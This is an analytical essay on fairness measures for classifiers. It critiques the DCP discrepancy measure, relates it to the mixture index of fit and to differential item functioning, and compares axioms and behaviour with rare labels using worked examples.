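The abstract of the 2020 paper calls the baseline "ideally fair" behavior, which overstates it. The baseline is the treatment that leaves the fewest people unexplained, and that treatment can be a bad one. Suppose group A had 1,000 people with the condition and group B had 4,000, with the same miss rates as before. Group B's 40% miss rate would then be the baseline, and the people counted as treated differently would be 500 members of group A whom the classifier correctly identified, even though they are not the ones harmed.

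The baseline also doesn't have to match any actual group. With the original sizes, if the classifier wrongly flagged only 5% of group B's healthy members instead of 20%, using group A's 10% as the baseline would leave 500 healthy people in group B outside it. Using group B's 5% would leave only 211 healthy people in group A outside it, so 5% is the better choice. The baseline would then combine group A's miss rate with group B's false positive rate, a combination that no group receives.

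The example also shows DCP rising from 3.6% to 4.6% even though the gap in false positive rates falls from 10 points to 5 and the classifier makes 150 fewer mistakes. Previously, the extra false positives were in the small group, and 111 people were enough to explain them. Now they are in a group with four times as many healthy members, so explaining even a smaller gap takes more people. Someone who wants to know how many people a disparity affects may accept this, but anyone asking how different the groups' chances are will find it perverse.

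### More than two classes

When there are three or more possible predictions, a single η has to account for all of a cell's probabilities at once. Rearranging the mixture equation gives the nuisance distribution:

n(z) = a(z) + (b(z) − a(z))/η

As η gets smaller, each n(z) moves further from a(z), until one of them reaches 0 or 1 and η can shrink no more. Each prediction sets its own lower limit, η(a(z), b(z)), by the same reasoning as with two classes, and the cell's η must satisfy the strictest one. This is how Sabato and colleagues arrive at the general formula:

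DCP = Σ over true labels y of [ the minimum, over baseline rows a, of Σ over groups g of mass(g, y) × (the largest η(a(z), b(z)) over all predictions z) ]

A baseline row lists one probability for each prediction, and these probabilities add up to 1. The values b(z) are the corresponding row of group g's confusion matrix.

For each cell, the largest η in this formula simplifies to 1 minus the smallest ratio b(z)/a(z) over predictions with a(z) > 0. This is because the probabilities n(z) add up to 1, so if none is negative, none can exceed 1. Only predictions that are rarer in the cell than under the baseline can therefore set the limit.

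In the heart attack example, the classifier recognizes 70% of cases in each group and labels the rest as strokes in group 1 and anxiety attacks in group 2. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients. If group 1's row is the baseline, the baseline rate of stroke predictions is 30%. The classifier never predicts a stroke in group 2, so the smallest ratio there is 0, and all 1,000 patients in group 2 fall outside the baseline. If group 2's row is the baseline instead, all 1,000 patients in group 1 fall outside it.

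A baseline that always recognizes a heart attack does better. The smallest ratio is then 0.7 in both groups, so the baseline excludes 300 patients in each, 600 in total. These are exactly the patients the classifier misdiagnosed. No other baseline can do better, because ever predicting a stroke excludes all of group 2, and ever predicting an anxiety attack excludes all of group 1.

Here the best baseline is not either group's row, so the shortcut of trying each group's observed values no longer works. Sabato and colleagues know of no efficient method for computing multiclass DCP exactly, so they calculate upper and lower bounds.

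An auditor who regards all wrong diagnoses as equally bad can merge them into one category before computing DCP. DCP for the heart attack patients then drops to zero, because both groups have the same rate of correct diagnosis. Sabato and colleagues show that merging predictions this way can never increase DCP.

### What the share counts

"Treated differently" could mean receiving a different prediction or going through a different process. DCP counts the second. In the screening example, 250 people in group B who have the condition fall outside the baseline, and the classifier misses all of them. The baseline treatment would also have missed 20% of them, or 50 people, so only 200 would have received a different prediction.

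A clinic could produce the same pattern by losing patients' files. If it lost 250 files from group B and recorded those patients as healthy, it would have treated 250 people differently, although the classifier would have missed 50 of them even with their files.

The repair share is the smallest share of the population whose predictions would have to change for the groups' rates to match. In the screening example, 200 people with the condition and 100 healthy people, all in group B, would need different predictions, so the repair share is 3%, compared with a DCP of 3.6%. DCP is never smaller than the repair share, because η is never smaller than the gap between a cell and the baseline.

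When a real process has gone wrong for some people, as with the lost files, it makes sense to count everyone who went through it. Most audits have only the rates and no evidence of a separate process. In that case the repair share seems the more natural number, since it counts predictions that would have to change. Neither number identifies individuals. The 250 people are among the 400 whom the classifier missed, but there is no fact about which of the 400 they are.

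The discrepancy adds unfairness and error. In the screening example, the classifier is wrong about all 361 people outside the baseline, so they contribute to both. That is reasonable if an unfair mistake is worse than an ordinary one, but it means the discrepancy is not a count of distinct people.

DCP is also the smallest share of the population that must be removed for the rest to satisfy equalized odds. This third reading requires no hidden treatments. Removing 250 of the missed patients in group B and 111 of its wrongly flagged members leaves 750 people with the condition in that group, of whom the classifier misses 150, and 889 healthy people, of whom it flags 89. Those rates are 20% and 10%, the same as in group A, so the remaining 9,639 people in the population satisfy equalized odds.

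### The mixture index of fit

Under that reading, DCP is a special case of a much older statistic. Rudas, Clogg and Lindsay introduced that statistic in *A New Index of Fit Based on Mixture Methods* (1994) to better judge how well a simple model describes a table of counts. The usual tests reject almost any model if the sample is large enough, and p-values cause the same problem in fairness audits.

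One example table classifies 25,263 observations by annual income and number of children. Another classifies 592 people by hair color and eye color. The chi-squared statistic, the standard measure of evidence against independence, is 569 for income and children and 138 for hair and eye color. The first number is larger mostly because the sample is larger, so the difference doesn't show that income and children are more closely related.

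Rudas and colleagues asked instead what share of the population the model fails to describe. They wrote the table of observed proportions P as a mixture:

P = (1 − π) × Π₁ + π × Π₂

The population is split into two parts. The first, Π₁, must fit the model exactly, while the second, Π₂, can have any distribution. The index π* is the smallest share of the population that Π₂ can make up. It is about 10% for income and children and 30% for hair and eye color, so the hair and eye color sample is further from independence, even though it is smaller.

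DCP is π* for the model in which the prediction is independent of the group given the true label, which is equalized odds. We can see why the two numbers are equal from the tables that fit this model. They can have any number of people in each cell, but everyone with the same true label must have the same prediction probabilities a(z).

The task is then to keep as many people as possible from each cell while giving those who remain the proportions a(z). If a share 1 − η of a cell remains, then (1 − η)a(z) of the cell remains with prediction z. This can't be more than b(z), the share that originally had that prediction. The mixture equation for DCP imposes the same condition, because n(z) can't be negative. Both indices use the proportions a(z) that leave the fewest people out, so they are equal for any number of groups and classes.

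Neither Sabato and Yom-Tov nor Sabato and colleagues discuss π* in their reviews of related work, and they seem to have arrived at the same quantity independently, from a different problem. This is mildly encouraging for DCP, since statisticians with no stake in algorithmic fairness also found the quantity worth measuring. Because the two quantities are the same, results about π* also apply to DCP.

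Rudas and colleagues show that π* never rises when a more permissive model replaces a stricter one. The result about merging predictions is an instance of this, because equalized odds is easier to satisfy after the merger. They also consider a table with two rows, 60 and 20 in the first and 20 and 60 in the second. Its π* is one third, and it stays the same if every count is divided by ten, although chi-squared falls from 40 to 4. Removing 53⅓ observations from either of the entries that contain 60 makes the table fit independence, so π* measures the size of the misfit but doesn't locate it. They also warn that estimates of π* tend to be too high in small samples, so the same is true of estimates of DCP.

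The contrast between DCP and the repair share also has a precedent. Rudas and colleagues report π* alongside the index of dissimilarity, the share of observations that would have to move to another entry of the table to match the model's fitted values. The index is 5.6% for income and children and 18.4% for hair and eye color, well below π* in both cases. Like the repair share, it counts observations that must change rather than be removed, but it measures the distance to the fitted values instead of the nearest table that satisfies the model.

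### An earlier use in test fairness

Educational researchers applied π* to fairness more than two decades before DCP. A test question has "differential item functioning" if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. The structure is the same as for equalized odds, with the answer in place of the prediction and a measure of ability, usually the total test score, in place of the true label. Rudas and Zwick (1997), in *Estimating the Importance of Differential Item Functioning*, used π* to estimate the smallest share of test takers whose removal would leave a question free of such differences. (They had already proposed the method in a 1995 report by Rudas and Zwick with the same title, for the Educational Testing Service.)

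For two groups and a right-or-wrong answer, they give a formula that needs no search for a baseline. Applied to the people with the condition in the screening example, it starts from the odds ratio. The classifier catches 3,200 and misses 800 in group A, and it catches 600 and misses 400 in group B, so the ratio is

(3,200 × 400)/(800 × 600) = 2.67

The number of people to remove is the smaller of the two counts in the numerator, multiplied by 1 minus the inverse of the odds ratio:

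400 × (1 − 1/2.67) = 250

DCP gives the same number. For healthy people, the odds ratio is 2.25, so the same method removes 200 × (1 − 1/2.25) = 111. If the odds ratio is below 1, the method uses the two counts in the denominator instead of those in the numerator, and the ratio itself instead of its inverse. So the whole DCP calculation for two groups and two classes was in print by 1997.

Rudas and Zwick tried the method on simulated answers from 1,000 people, half in each group. They made one question harder for the second group than for people of equal ability in the first. The difference was not significant under the Mantel-Haenszel test, a standard method that combines the odds ratios at all score levels. The estimate of π* was about 7%, with a lower confidence limit of 5.5%, which they counted as a success.

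The evidence is weaker than it looks. The 1,000 people were spread over 76 possible scores, about 13 per score, and more than half of the resulting tables had at least one empty entry. Chance differences in such small tables raise the estimate of π* even when a question is fair. The demonstration did not include a fair question for comparison, and to be convincing it needed to show that the estimate was clearly lower for one.

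The second test used real answers from 9,104 male and 4,118 female students who took the 1993 Advanced Placement exam in physics. Among the first ten questions, π*, the share of students outside the model, ranged from 2% to 6%. Only question 4 was substantially biased against women by the Educational Testing Service's usual criteria. Men had twice the odds of answering it correctly as women with the same total score. But π* was only 4% for that question, compared with 6% for question 7, where the odds ratio was lower, at 1.49.

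An examiner would rewrite question 4 first if ranking the questions by odds ratio, but question 7 first if ranking them by share. The rankings can differ because, in the removal formula, the number of people to remove depends on the odds ratio and on how many men answered correctly and how many women answered incorrectly at each score level. A strong disparity among few people can therefore produce a smaller share than a weak disparity among many. For question 4, 81% of the students outside the model had scores below the median, so the disparity mostly affected weaker students.

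## The properties a measure should have

Two measures can rank the same disparities differently, as with the physics questions. One way to choose between them is to decide which properties any measure of unfairness should have, then look for a formula that has them. Economists have compared measures of income inequality this way for decades, and several researchers have applied the method to classifiers, though they disagree about which properties to require.

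### The requirements behind DCP

DCP's developers ask for six properties. Sabato and Yom-Tov give the first five, and Sabato and colleagues add the last for classifiers with more than two classes:

- The measure is zero exactly when the classifier meets equalized odds.
- It always lies between 0 and 1.
- Every value has a stated meaning.
- It is on the same scale as error.
- It stays informative when one label is much rarer than another.
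- It never rises when the auditor merges several predictions into one category.

The first property is that a measure should be zero only when there is no gap between any of the groups. Some measures lack it. The signed average does not have it, because positive and negative gaps can cancel. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) lists four ways to extend gaps in equalized odds to many groups, and one of them compares a chosen group with everyone else pooled together. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of sick people in the chosen group, 10% in a second group and 30% in a third, and the last two have equally many sick people. Their pooled miss rate is also 20%, so this formula gives a miss-rate gap of zero.

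The second property is easy to satisfy and doesn't guarantee much. In the screening example, DCP cannot exceed 20% however bad the classifier is, because if group A's matrix is the baseline, only people in group B can fall outside it. With two classes, DCP cannot exceed 50% for any number of groups. The baseline can be always right, which leaves out the people predicted wrongly, or always wrong, which leaves out everyone else. One of these two sets must be at most half of the population. A DCP of 3.6% is therefore closer to its maximum than it would be if DCP could reach 100%.

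Dividing the lower rate by the higher one, as in New York's audits, always gives a number between 0 and 1. Sabato and Yom-Tov's objection that ratios have no upper bound applies only when the higher rate can be the numerator.

They also say that DCP would be high if doctors were twice as likely to misdiagnose a rare disease in one group as in another. This is doubtful, because DCP weights each cell by its share of the population, so errors on a rare disease would add little to it.

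### Merging predictions

The last requirement is that merging two labels should never make a classifier look less fair, because merging relaxes the standard. Sabato and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts votes, where an auditor might decide that confusing two similar parties does no harm and treat them as one.

The largest gap can fail this test. Suppose a classifier gives heart attack patients one of four diagnoses, with these probabilities in two groups:

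| Prediction | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart attack | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Stroke | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Anxiety | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Indigestion | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

The largest gap is 10 points. If the auditor treats anxiety and indigestion as equivalent, because either diagnosis sends the patient home, the merged category has a probability of 20% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. The two gaps are in the same direction, so they add up, and the largest gap becomes 20 points.

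This takes at least four classes. Each group's probabilities add up to 1, so the signed gaps in a row add up to zero. With three classes, the gap for two merged predictions is therefore the same size as the gap for the third, which the auditor has already counted.

Merging two predictions cannot increase the sum of the absolute gaps. If the predictions have signed gaps d and e, their merged gap has absolute value |d + e|, which is at most |d| + |e|. In the example, the sum is 40 points before and after the merger.

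Merging predictions cannot raise DCP, which is the smallest share of people outside the baseline in any description of the cells as mixtures of a baseline and other treatments. Any such description still works after the same predictions are merged throughout it, and it leaves the same share of people outside the baseline. DCP can fall only if merging makes a better description available. If each group in the table has 1,000 patients, the best baseline leaves out about 80 people from group 1 and 233 from group 2, both before and after the merger.

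Ratios also have this property, because merging can't reduce the lowest ratio. If each of two rates in one group is at least half the corresponding rate in another, their sum is also at least half the other group's sum, and the same holds for any other fraction.

The flaw in the largest gap is easy to fix with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps over all predictions for a given pair of groups and true label. The revised measure is the largest of these distances across all pairs of groups and true labels. It is 20 points for the heart attack patients with or without the merger. With two classes, it equals the ordinary largest gap.

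### Inequality in benefits

Speicher and colleagues start from a different idea of unfairness. They give each person a benefit that depends on what the classifier predicts and what the person deserves, and then measure how unequal the benefits are. For a loan or some other desirable prediction, person i's benefit is

b(i) = Ŷ(i) − Y(i) + 1

A correct prediction is worth 1, a false positive 2, since the person gets more than he deserves, and a miss 0.

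An inequality measure should have five properties. Anonymity means that the measure depends only on the benefits, not on who receives them. Population invariance means that copying every person the same number of times doesn't change the measure. The transfer principle means that moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one reduces the measure, provided the transfer doesn't reverse which of them is better off. Zero normalization means that the measure is zero when everyone has the same benefit. Subgroup decomposability means that the measure can be split into inequality between groups and inequality within them.

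The generalized entropy indices satisfy all five. For n people with mean benefit μ, and any constant α other than 0 or 1, the index is

E = 1/(nα(α − 1)) × Σ [(b(i)/μ)^α − 1], summed over all n people

Speicher and colleagues set α to 2 in their experiments, which makes E the variance of the benefits divided by 2μ². These indices are also scale-invariant, so doubling every benefit leaves them unchanged. Anthony Shorrocks proved in 1980 that no other smooth, decomposable index is both scale-invariant and population-invariant.

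Their ten loan applicants make a convenient test. These are the benefits each classifier gives:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum of squares | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 14 | 0.2 |
| Classifier 2 | 0, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 16 | 0.3 |

The mean is 1 for both classifiers, so E is (14 − 10)/20 = 0.2 for classifier 1 and (16 − 10)/20 = 0.3 for classifier 2. Speicher and colleagues conclude that classifier 2 is more unfair to individuals.

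But this ranking is the same as ranking by number of errors. Whenever a classifier makes as many false positives as false negatives, the mean benefit is 1 and E is half the error rate, so error rates of 40% and 60% give 20% and 30% here. The overall index also doesn't depend on which group the mistakes affect, as anonymity requires. It is zero only if everyone gets the same benefit, which in practice means the classifier makes no mistakes. A coin toss therefore gets a positive score even though it satisfies equalized odds.

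The between-group part is the inequality left after replacing each person's benefit with their group's average. For classifier 1, the averages are 1, 1.25 and 0.75, so inequality between groups contributes 0.025, and inequality within them contributes 0.175. For classifier 2, undeserved loans and undeserved refusals again cancel out within each group, so all three averages are 1. The between-group part is therefore zero, even though this classifier is wrong about everyone in group 1.

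To avoid this, an auditor can choose benefits that match the criterion. For equal false positive rates, Speicher and colleagues look only at people without the condition and assign a benefit of 1 to a correct prediction and 0 to a false positive. The between-group part is then zero exactly when the groups' false positive rates are equal. Equalized odds needs a second index for miss rates and a way to combine the two.

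### How the parts trade off

Splitting the index into between-group and within-group parts shows that reducing unfairness between groups can increase it within them. Suppose two developers must reach the same accuracy. The first minimizes the total index and breaks ties in favor of a lower between-group part, while the second minimizes only the between-group part. If the second developer's classifier has a lower between-group part than the first's, its total must be higher, because otherwise the first developer would have chosen it. With a lower between-group part and a higher total, it must also have a higher within-group part.

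Speicher and colleagues looked for this effect in ProPublica's COMPAS data on criminal defendants. They trained a model on 5,786 defendants to predict reoffending, and constrained it to bring the false negative rates of white and non-white defendants closer together. As they tightened the constraint, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total inequality rose over part of the range. In an unconstrained model, the between-group part of inequality never exceeded about 0.01, while the total reached almost 0.6 at some thresholds. Dividing defendants into finer groups, such as combinations of sex, race and age, increased the between-group share.

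I would not conclude from the small between-group part that group unfairness is a minor problem. Everyone the classifier predicts correctly has a benefit of 1, so inequality within a group comes entirely from mistakes. A model that is wrong about a third of defendants will have a large within-group part even if it treats the groups identically. Speicher and colleagues accept that there can be legal reasons to look only at differences between groups.

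### Equality and welfare

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, apply their requirements to the number that a developer minimizes. They calculate the average loss in each group and combine the results with an "aggregator" that rises with both the overall average and the spread between groups. In the screening example, with error as the loss, the groups' losses are 15% and 30%, the average is 18% and the standard deviation, weighted by group size, is 6 points. (For two groups of equal size, the standard deviation is half the gap.)

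One of their axioms is monotonicity, which requires that the aggregator's score not improve when some groups do worse and none does better. The average plus three times the standard deviation violates this axiom. It gives 18 + 3 × 6 = 36 for the screening classifier, but if group A's error rose to 30%, the score would improve to 30. Their axioms lead to a class of risk measures used in finance to judge uncertain losses. One such measure, conditional value at risk, is the average loss over a chosen worst-off fraction of the population. In the screening example, it is 21% for the worst-off half, which consists of all of group B and three-eighths of group A.

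In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) argue that equality isn't enough. They ask which model a cautious person would choose without knowing whose position she would occupy. They take four requirements from welfare economics. The score must improve if everyone is better off, and it must stay the same if people swap benefits. The ranking of two models must not depend on people whose benefits are the same under both, and it must not change when all benefits are rescaled. Together with continuity, these requirements leave a single family of formulas, which includes the sum of b^α for positive α, where b is a person's benefit. Heidari and colleagues choose α between 0 and 1 so that the score also satisfies the transfer principle.

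They illustrate the argument with four models that each affect five people. The last two columns show the entropy index with α = 2 and the average square root of the benefit, which corresponds to α = ½ in their family.

| Model | Benefits | Entropy index (lower is fairer) | Average square root (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.047 | 0.884 |
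| C | 1 for everyone | 0 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.016 | 0.996 |

The entropy index ranks A above D, although four of the five people gain under D and the fifth loses only 0.02. It also gives A and C the same score, even though everyone is better off under C. Zero normalization requires those scores to be equal, while Heidari and colleagues' first axiom requires C to have a better one, so no measure can satisfy both.

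Gaps and DCP measure equality between groups, not accuracy. If the screening classifier made 1,200 more mistakes about group A, raising that group's error rates to match group B's, every gap and DCP would fall to zero without helping anyone in group B. Reversing every prediction changes neither the gaps nor DCP, so a classifier that is always wrong scores as well as one that is always right. Speicher and colleagues make this objection to an earlier criterion of individual fairness, and it applies equally to any measure of equalized odds. An auditor therefore has to report the classifier's error alongside any such measure.

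### Behavior across class and group proportions

Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, examined six differences between a protected group and everyone else. These were the differences in accuracy, selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate, and the shares of positive and of negative predictions that are correct. They generated all 553,270,671 tables that divide 56 people among the eight combinations of two groups, two labels and two predictions, and calculated all six differences for each table.

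They then checked how the distribution of each difference changed with the proportion of positive labels and the size of the protected group. They list eight desirable properties, including a stable distribution, symmetry between the groups, a wide range of possible values, a nearly constant chance of a perfect score, and few undefined results.

Every distribution shifted with the class proportions. The gaps in accuracy and selection rates shifted least, kept many distinct values, and had an almost constant chance of being zero. The gap in true positive rates did much worse when positives were scarce, and the gap in false positive rates did much worse when negatives were scarce. Group proportions hardly changed the shape of these two distributions but made undefined values more common. The two measures based on correct predictions became skewed toward one group when the groups differed in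 size.

In the most extreme case, only two of the 56 people are positive, and there are ten ways to distribute them between the groups and between hits and misses. In six of them, one group has no positives and therefore no true positive rate, so the gap is undefined. In the other four, each group has one positive and a rate of either 0% or 100%. The gap is zero in two of these cases and 100 points in the other two, once in each direction. So half of the defined results are perfect scores, for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

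The gaps in accuracy and selection rates avoid this problem because both rates use the size of the whole group as the denominator, so they are undefined only when a group is empty. The study did not include DCP, but DCP doesn't need a rate for an empty cell because the cell has no mass.

Brzezinski and colleagues also trained six kinds of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from the Adult income data, repeating each setting 50 times. The results broadly matched the theory. As the share of high earners varied, the gaps in accuracy and selection rates were the most stable, and the two measures based on correct predictions were the least stable.

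The study is more useful as a warning about small cells than as a guide to choosing a measure. It treats all 553 million tables as equally likely, including those of classifiers that are nearly always wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that using only 56 people may exaggerate the number of perfect and undefined scores. More importantly, a stable measure may not be relevant to an audit. The gap in selection rates is stable partly because it ignores the true label, so an auditor can't use it to check whether a classifier meets equalized odds.

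### Scoring the measures

The table below applies these requirements to five measures. The largest gap and the summed gaps cover every combination of two groups, a true label and a prediction. The ratio measure is 1 minus the lowest ratio between two groups' rates over the same comparisons, so 0 means equality. The entropy index is the overall index for the benefits 0, 1 and 2, with α = 2.

| Requirement | Largest gap | Summed gaps | Ratio | Entropy index | DCP |
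| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero exactly when equalized odds holds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: zero only without mistakes | Yes |
| Between 0 and 1 | Yes | No: grows with groups and classes | Yes, with the lower rate on top | No: no limit as mean benefit nears zero | Yes |
| Stated meaning | Yes: difference in one probability | No: adds shares of different cells | Yes: relative shortfall in one rate | No: depends on the benefit values | Yes: share of people outside the baseline |
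| Same scale as error | No: share of a cell | No | No | No: has no unit | Yes |
| Keeps its size when a label is rare | Yes: compares rates within a label | Yes | Yes | No: counts people | No: counts people |
| Never rises after merging | No: can rise with four or more classes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the merged category's benefit | Yes |
| Always falls after a transfer to the worse-off | No: ignores groups in the middle | Yes, for groups of equal size | No: ignores groups in the middle | Yes | No: can stay the same |
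| Gives larger groups more weight | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Defined when a cell is empty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In the transfer row, correct predictions are the benefit and, except for the entropy index, transfers are between groups with the same true label. Suppose three groups each have 1,000 sick people, with miss rates of 20%, 20% and 40%. If the classifier then misses 50 more people in the second group and 50 fewer in the third, the rates become 20%, 25% and 35%. The groups are now more equal, and the largest gap has fallen from 20 points to 15. DCP stays the same, because each additional miss above the baseline rate counts equally in every group. With a baseline of 20%, 250 people fall outside it before the change, all from the third group, and 62.5 + 187.5 = 250 fall outside it afterwards.

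The largest gap has a similar weakness, because a change that affects only groups between the two extremes does not alter it. This supports one of Sabato and colleagues' criticisms, that difference-based measures can fail to distinguish classifiers with different degrees of bias. But the example shows that DCP can fail in the same way.

Measures that satisfy more requirements can still disagree about particular cases. Speicher and colleagues consider people without the condition, of whom 70% belong to group A and 30% to group B. One classifier has a higher false positive rate in group A, and the other has a higher rate in group B. The DCP column gives the share of these people who fall outside the baseline.

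| False positive rates | Gap | Between-group index | DCP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% in A, 60% in B | 20 points | 0.06 | 7.5% |
| 60% in A, 80% in B | 20 points | 0.04 | 15% |

The classifiers are equally unfair by the gap, but the first is worse by the entropy index and the second is twice as bad by DCP. The entropy index differs only because it divides by the square of the mean benefit, and the first classifier makes more false positives overall. The size-weighted variance between the groups is the same in both rows, although Speicher and colleagues use the example to show that their index takes account of group size. If a false positive were a benefit, as it is for a loan applicant, the index would be about 0.008 for the first classifier and 0.010 for the second, reversing the ranking.

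DCP differs for another reason. Group A's rate is the best baseline in both rows. Group B's rate is 20 points below it in the first row, where it could be at most 80 points below, and 20 points above it in the second, where it could be at most 40 points above.

### Whether the lists are neutral

Each measure predictably does well on its own developers' list of properties. Requiring unfairness and error to share a scale excludes every comparison of rates. An auditor needs that common scale to use the discrepancy, but not to report unfairness and error separately. Requiring decomposability similarly rules out the Gini index, the best-known measure of income inequality.

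Some requirements contradict each other. Speicher and colleagues want a measure to reflect group size. In slides presenting a measure called differential fairness, Foulds (2019) counts it as an advantage that the measure does not give less weight to small intersectional groups, such as women of one race. Both positions are reasonable because they suit different questions.

Researchers also disagree about which measures are easy to interpret. Brzezinski and colleagues chose differences over ratios partly because they found differences easier to interpret, while DCP's developers say that neither has a direct interpretation.

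Even the requirement that equality should score zero rests on a moral view. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) classifies the usual fairness scores as egalitarian and describes two alternatives. One scores a system by how well the worst-off group does, and the other gives extra weight to benefits for disadvantaged groups. Neither alternative would reward a developer for making the screening classifier worse for group A.

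The requirements are still useful for finding defects. A formula that gives zero when the groups' error rates differ is a bad measure of equalized odds under any view of distributive justice. The merging test also exposes a flaw in the largest gap, and fixing it has no drawbacks.

The repair share satisfies every requirement on DCP's list that DCP does, so the list doesn't single out DCP in the way that Shorrocks's theorem singles out the entropy indices. The repair share is zero exactly when equalized odds holds, it is a share of the population, and merging can't increase it, because any set of changes that equalizes the original rates also equalizes the merged ones. With several classes it is also easier to calculate than DCP, since linear programming finds it exactly. An auditor who prefers DCP needs a reason from outside the list, such as evidence that some people actually went through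 a different process.

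## Rare outcomes and small groups

Many classifiers are used to detect something uncommon, such as a cancer or a wanted person, and many protected groups are small. DCP's developers argue that the older measures fail in these conditions. In 2022 Sabato and colleagues wrote that when some labels are very rare, a measure based on differences in rates would be "close to zero for all reasonable classifiers", and that one based on ratios could be meaninglessly high. Sabato and Yom-Tov repeated both objections in 2026.

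They are right about ratios, but their objection to differences holds only for some rates. It applies more to DCP than to the gap in miss rates.

### Which gaps shrink

Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people would raise about five false alarms for every real case, so a usable classifier normally has a much lower false positive rate. If that rate is 0.1% in one group and 0.2% in another, the gap is only 0.1 percentage points, even though healthy people in the second group are twice as likely to get a false alarm. There is also little room for a gap in selection rates, because a good classifier flags only about 1% of each group.

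Miss rates don't shrink in this way, because they are shares of the people who have the disease. If the classifier misses 20% of the cases in one group and 40% in the other, the gap is 20 percentage points whether the disease affects half the population or one person in 100,000.

When a label is rare, only some of the gaps in the confusion matrix shrink. A sensible classifier seldom predicts a rare label for people who don't have it, so the gaps between groups in those probabilities are small. For people who do have the label, the probabilities can take any value, and a disparity there will show up in the largest gap over the whole matrix. Donini and colleagues, whom Sabato and Yom-Tov cite as an example of the difference approach, compare true positive rates, and the gap in those rates doesn't depend on how rare the positive label is.

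Even a tiny gap in false positive rates can affect many people. A gap of 0.1 percentage points is one extra false alarm for every 1,000 healthy people. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, a program that screens a million healthy people from each group will produce 2,000 false alarms in one group and 1,000 in the other. Whether this difference matters depends on how much a false alarm harms the person who gets it, which can't be determined from the rates alone.

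Rare outcomes make the miss-rate gap harder to estimate. In the experiments by Brzezinski and colleagues on income data, high earners made up as little as 1% of a sample, or 11 of 1,100 people. The researchers tested each classifier on a third of the sample, which left three or four high earners, or about two per sex. With two people in each group, a true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the gap can only be 0, 50 or 100 points. Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that this gap may be less reliable when positives are scarce. This is a different problem from a gap that is always near zero, and it also affects DCP, which auditors calculate from the same rates.

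### Ratios with a small denominator

The objection to ratios is easy to confirm. Take the measure that Calmon and colleagues use, |p/q − 1|, and keep one group's false positive rate p at 0.2% while the other group's rate q falls:

| q | Gap | Calmon and colleagues' measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.19 points | 19 |
| 0.001% | 0.199 points | 199 |
| 0% | 0.2 points | Undefined |

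From the first row to the third, the gap roughly doubles, while the ratio measure becomes 199 times as large. Little changes for anyone in the first group, and healthy people in the second group go from very few false alarms to almost none.

The British face recognition figures show how unstable such a ratio can be. The false positive rate was 5.5% for Black subjects and 0.04% for white subjects, a ratio of about 138. If the white rate had been 0.08%, the ratio would have halved to about 69, but the gap would have fallen only from 5.46 percentage points to 5.42. Both ratios describe a severe disparity, but the exact number depends largely on a handful of mistakes about white subjects.

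Sabato and colleagues report that Calmon and colleagues themselves warn against using the ratio test when one of the rates is very small. Brzezinski and colleagues prefer differences to ratios partly for the same reason, since a difference always lies between −1 and 1 and leads to fewer divisions by zero.

Dividing the lower rate by the higher one keeps the ratio between 0 and 1 but does not solve the problem. If the classifier produces no false positives in one group, the ratio is 0, the worst possible score, whether the other group's false positive rate is 0.2% or 90%.

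### DCP for a rare condition

A modified version of the screening example can test DCP in the same way. Group A still has 8,000 members and group B has 2,000, and the classifier still misses 20% of cases in group A and 40% in group B. The false positive rate is now 10% in both groups, so the only disparity is among people with the condition.

| Share of each group with the condition | People with it in group B | Miss-rate gap | Selection-rate gap | DCP | People outside the baseline |
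| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1,000 | 20 points | 10 points | 2.5% | 250 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 points | 2 points | 0.5% | 50 |
| 5% | 100 | 20 points | 1 point | 0.25% | 25 |
| 1% | 20 | 20 points | 0.2 points | 0.05% | 5 |

In the last row, 80 people in group A and 20 in group B have the condition. The best baseline is group A's miss rate of 20%, and a quarter of the 20 people in group B are treated differently from it. That is 5 people out of 10,000, or 0.05%.

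DCP and the gap in selection rates both fall in exact proportion to the share of people with the condition, while the miss-rate gap stays the same. So if it is a defect for a measure to be near zero when labels are rare, DCP has that defect.

This contradicts Sabato and Yom-Tov's claim that DCP would be high for a rare disease misdiagnosed twice as often in one group as in another. The last row of the table is such a case, and its DCP is only 0.05%. More extreme miss rates would not raise DCP much. At most half of the people with the condition can fall outside the best baseline, for the same reason that total DCP can't exceed 50%. A condition that affects 1% of people can therefore add at most 0.5 percentage points to DCP through its miss rates.

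Perhaps they had in mind healthy people who are wrongly told that they have the disease. With false positive rates of 0.1% in group A and 0.2% in group B, DCP is about 0.02%. It is high, about 25%, if the rates are 40% and 80% and the groups are the same size, but nobody would use a classifier that diagnosed most healthy people with a rare disease.

The face recognition figures give a similar result. Suppose Black people made up 4% of the people searched and everyone else had the false positive rate of white subjects. The difference in false positives would then contribute only about 0.2% to DCP, even though the two rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

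Sabato and Yom-Tov also make a more modest claim, that DCP stays meaningful when labels are very unbalanced, and this one is correct. A DCP of 0.05% is small because few people have the condition, but it still means that at least 5 people in 10,000 fall outside any common baseline.

### With two groups, DCP is a weighted gap

For two groups and two classes, the published formula for DCP reduces to a short expression that shows where this behavior comes from.

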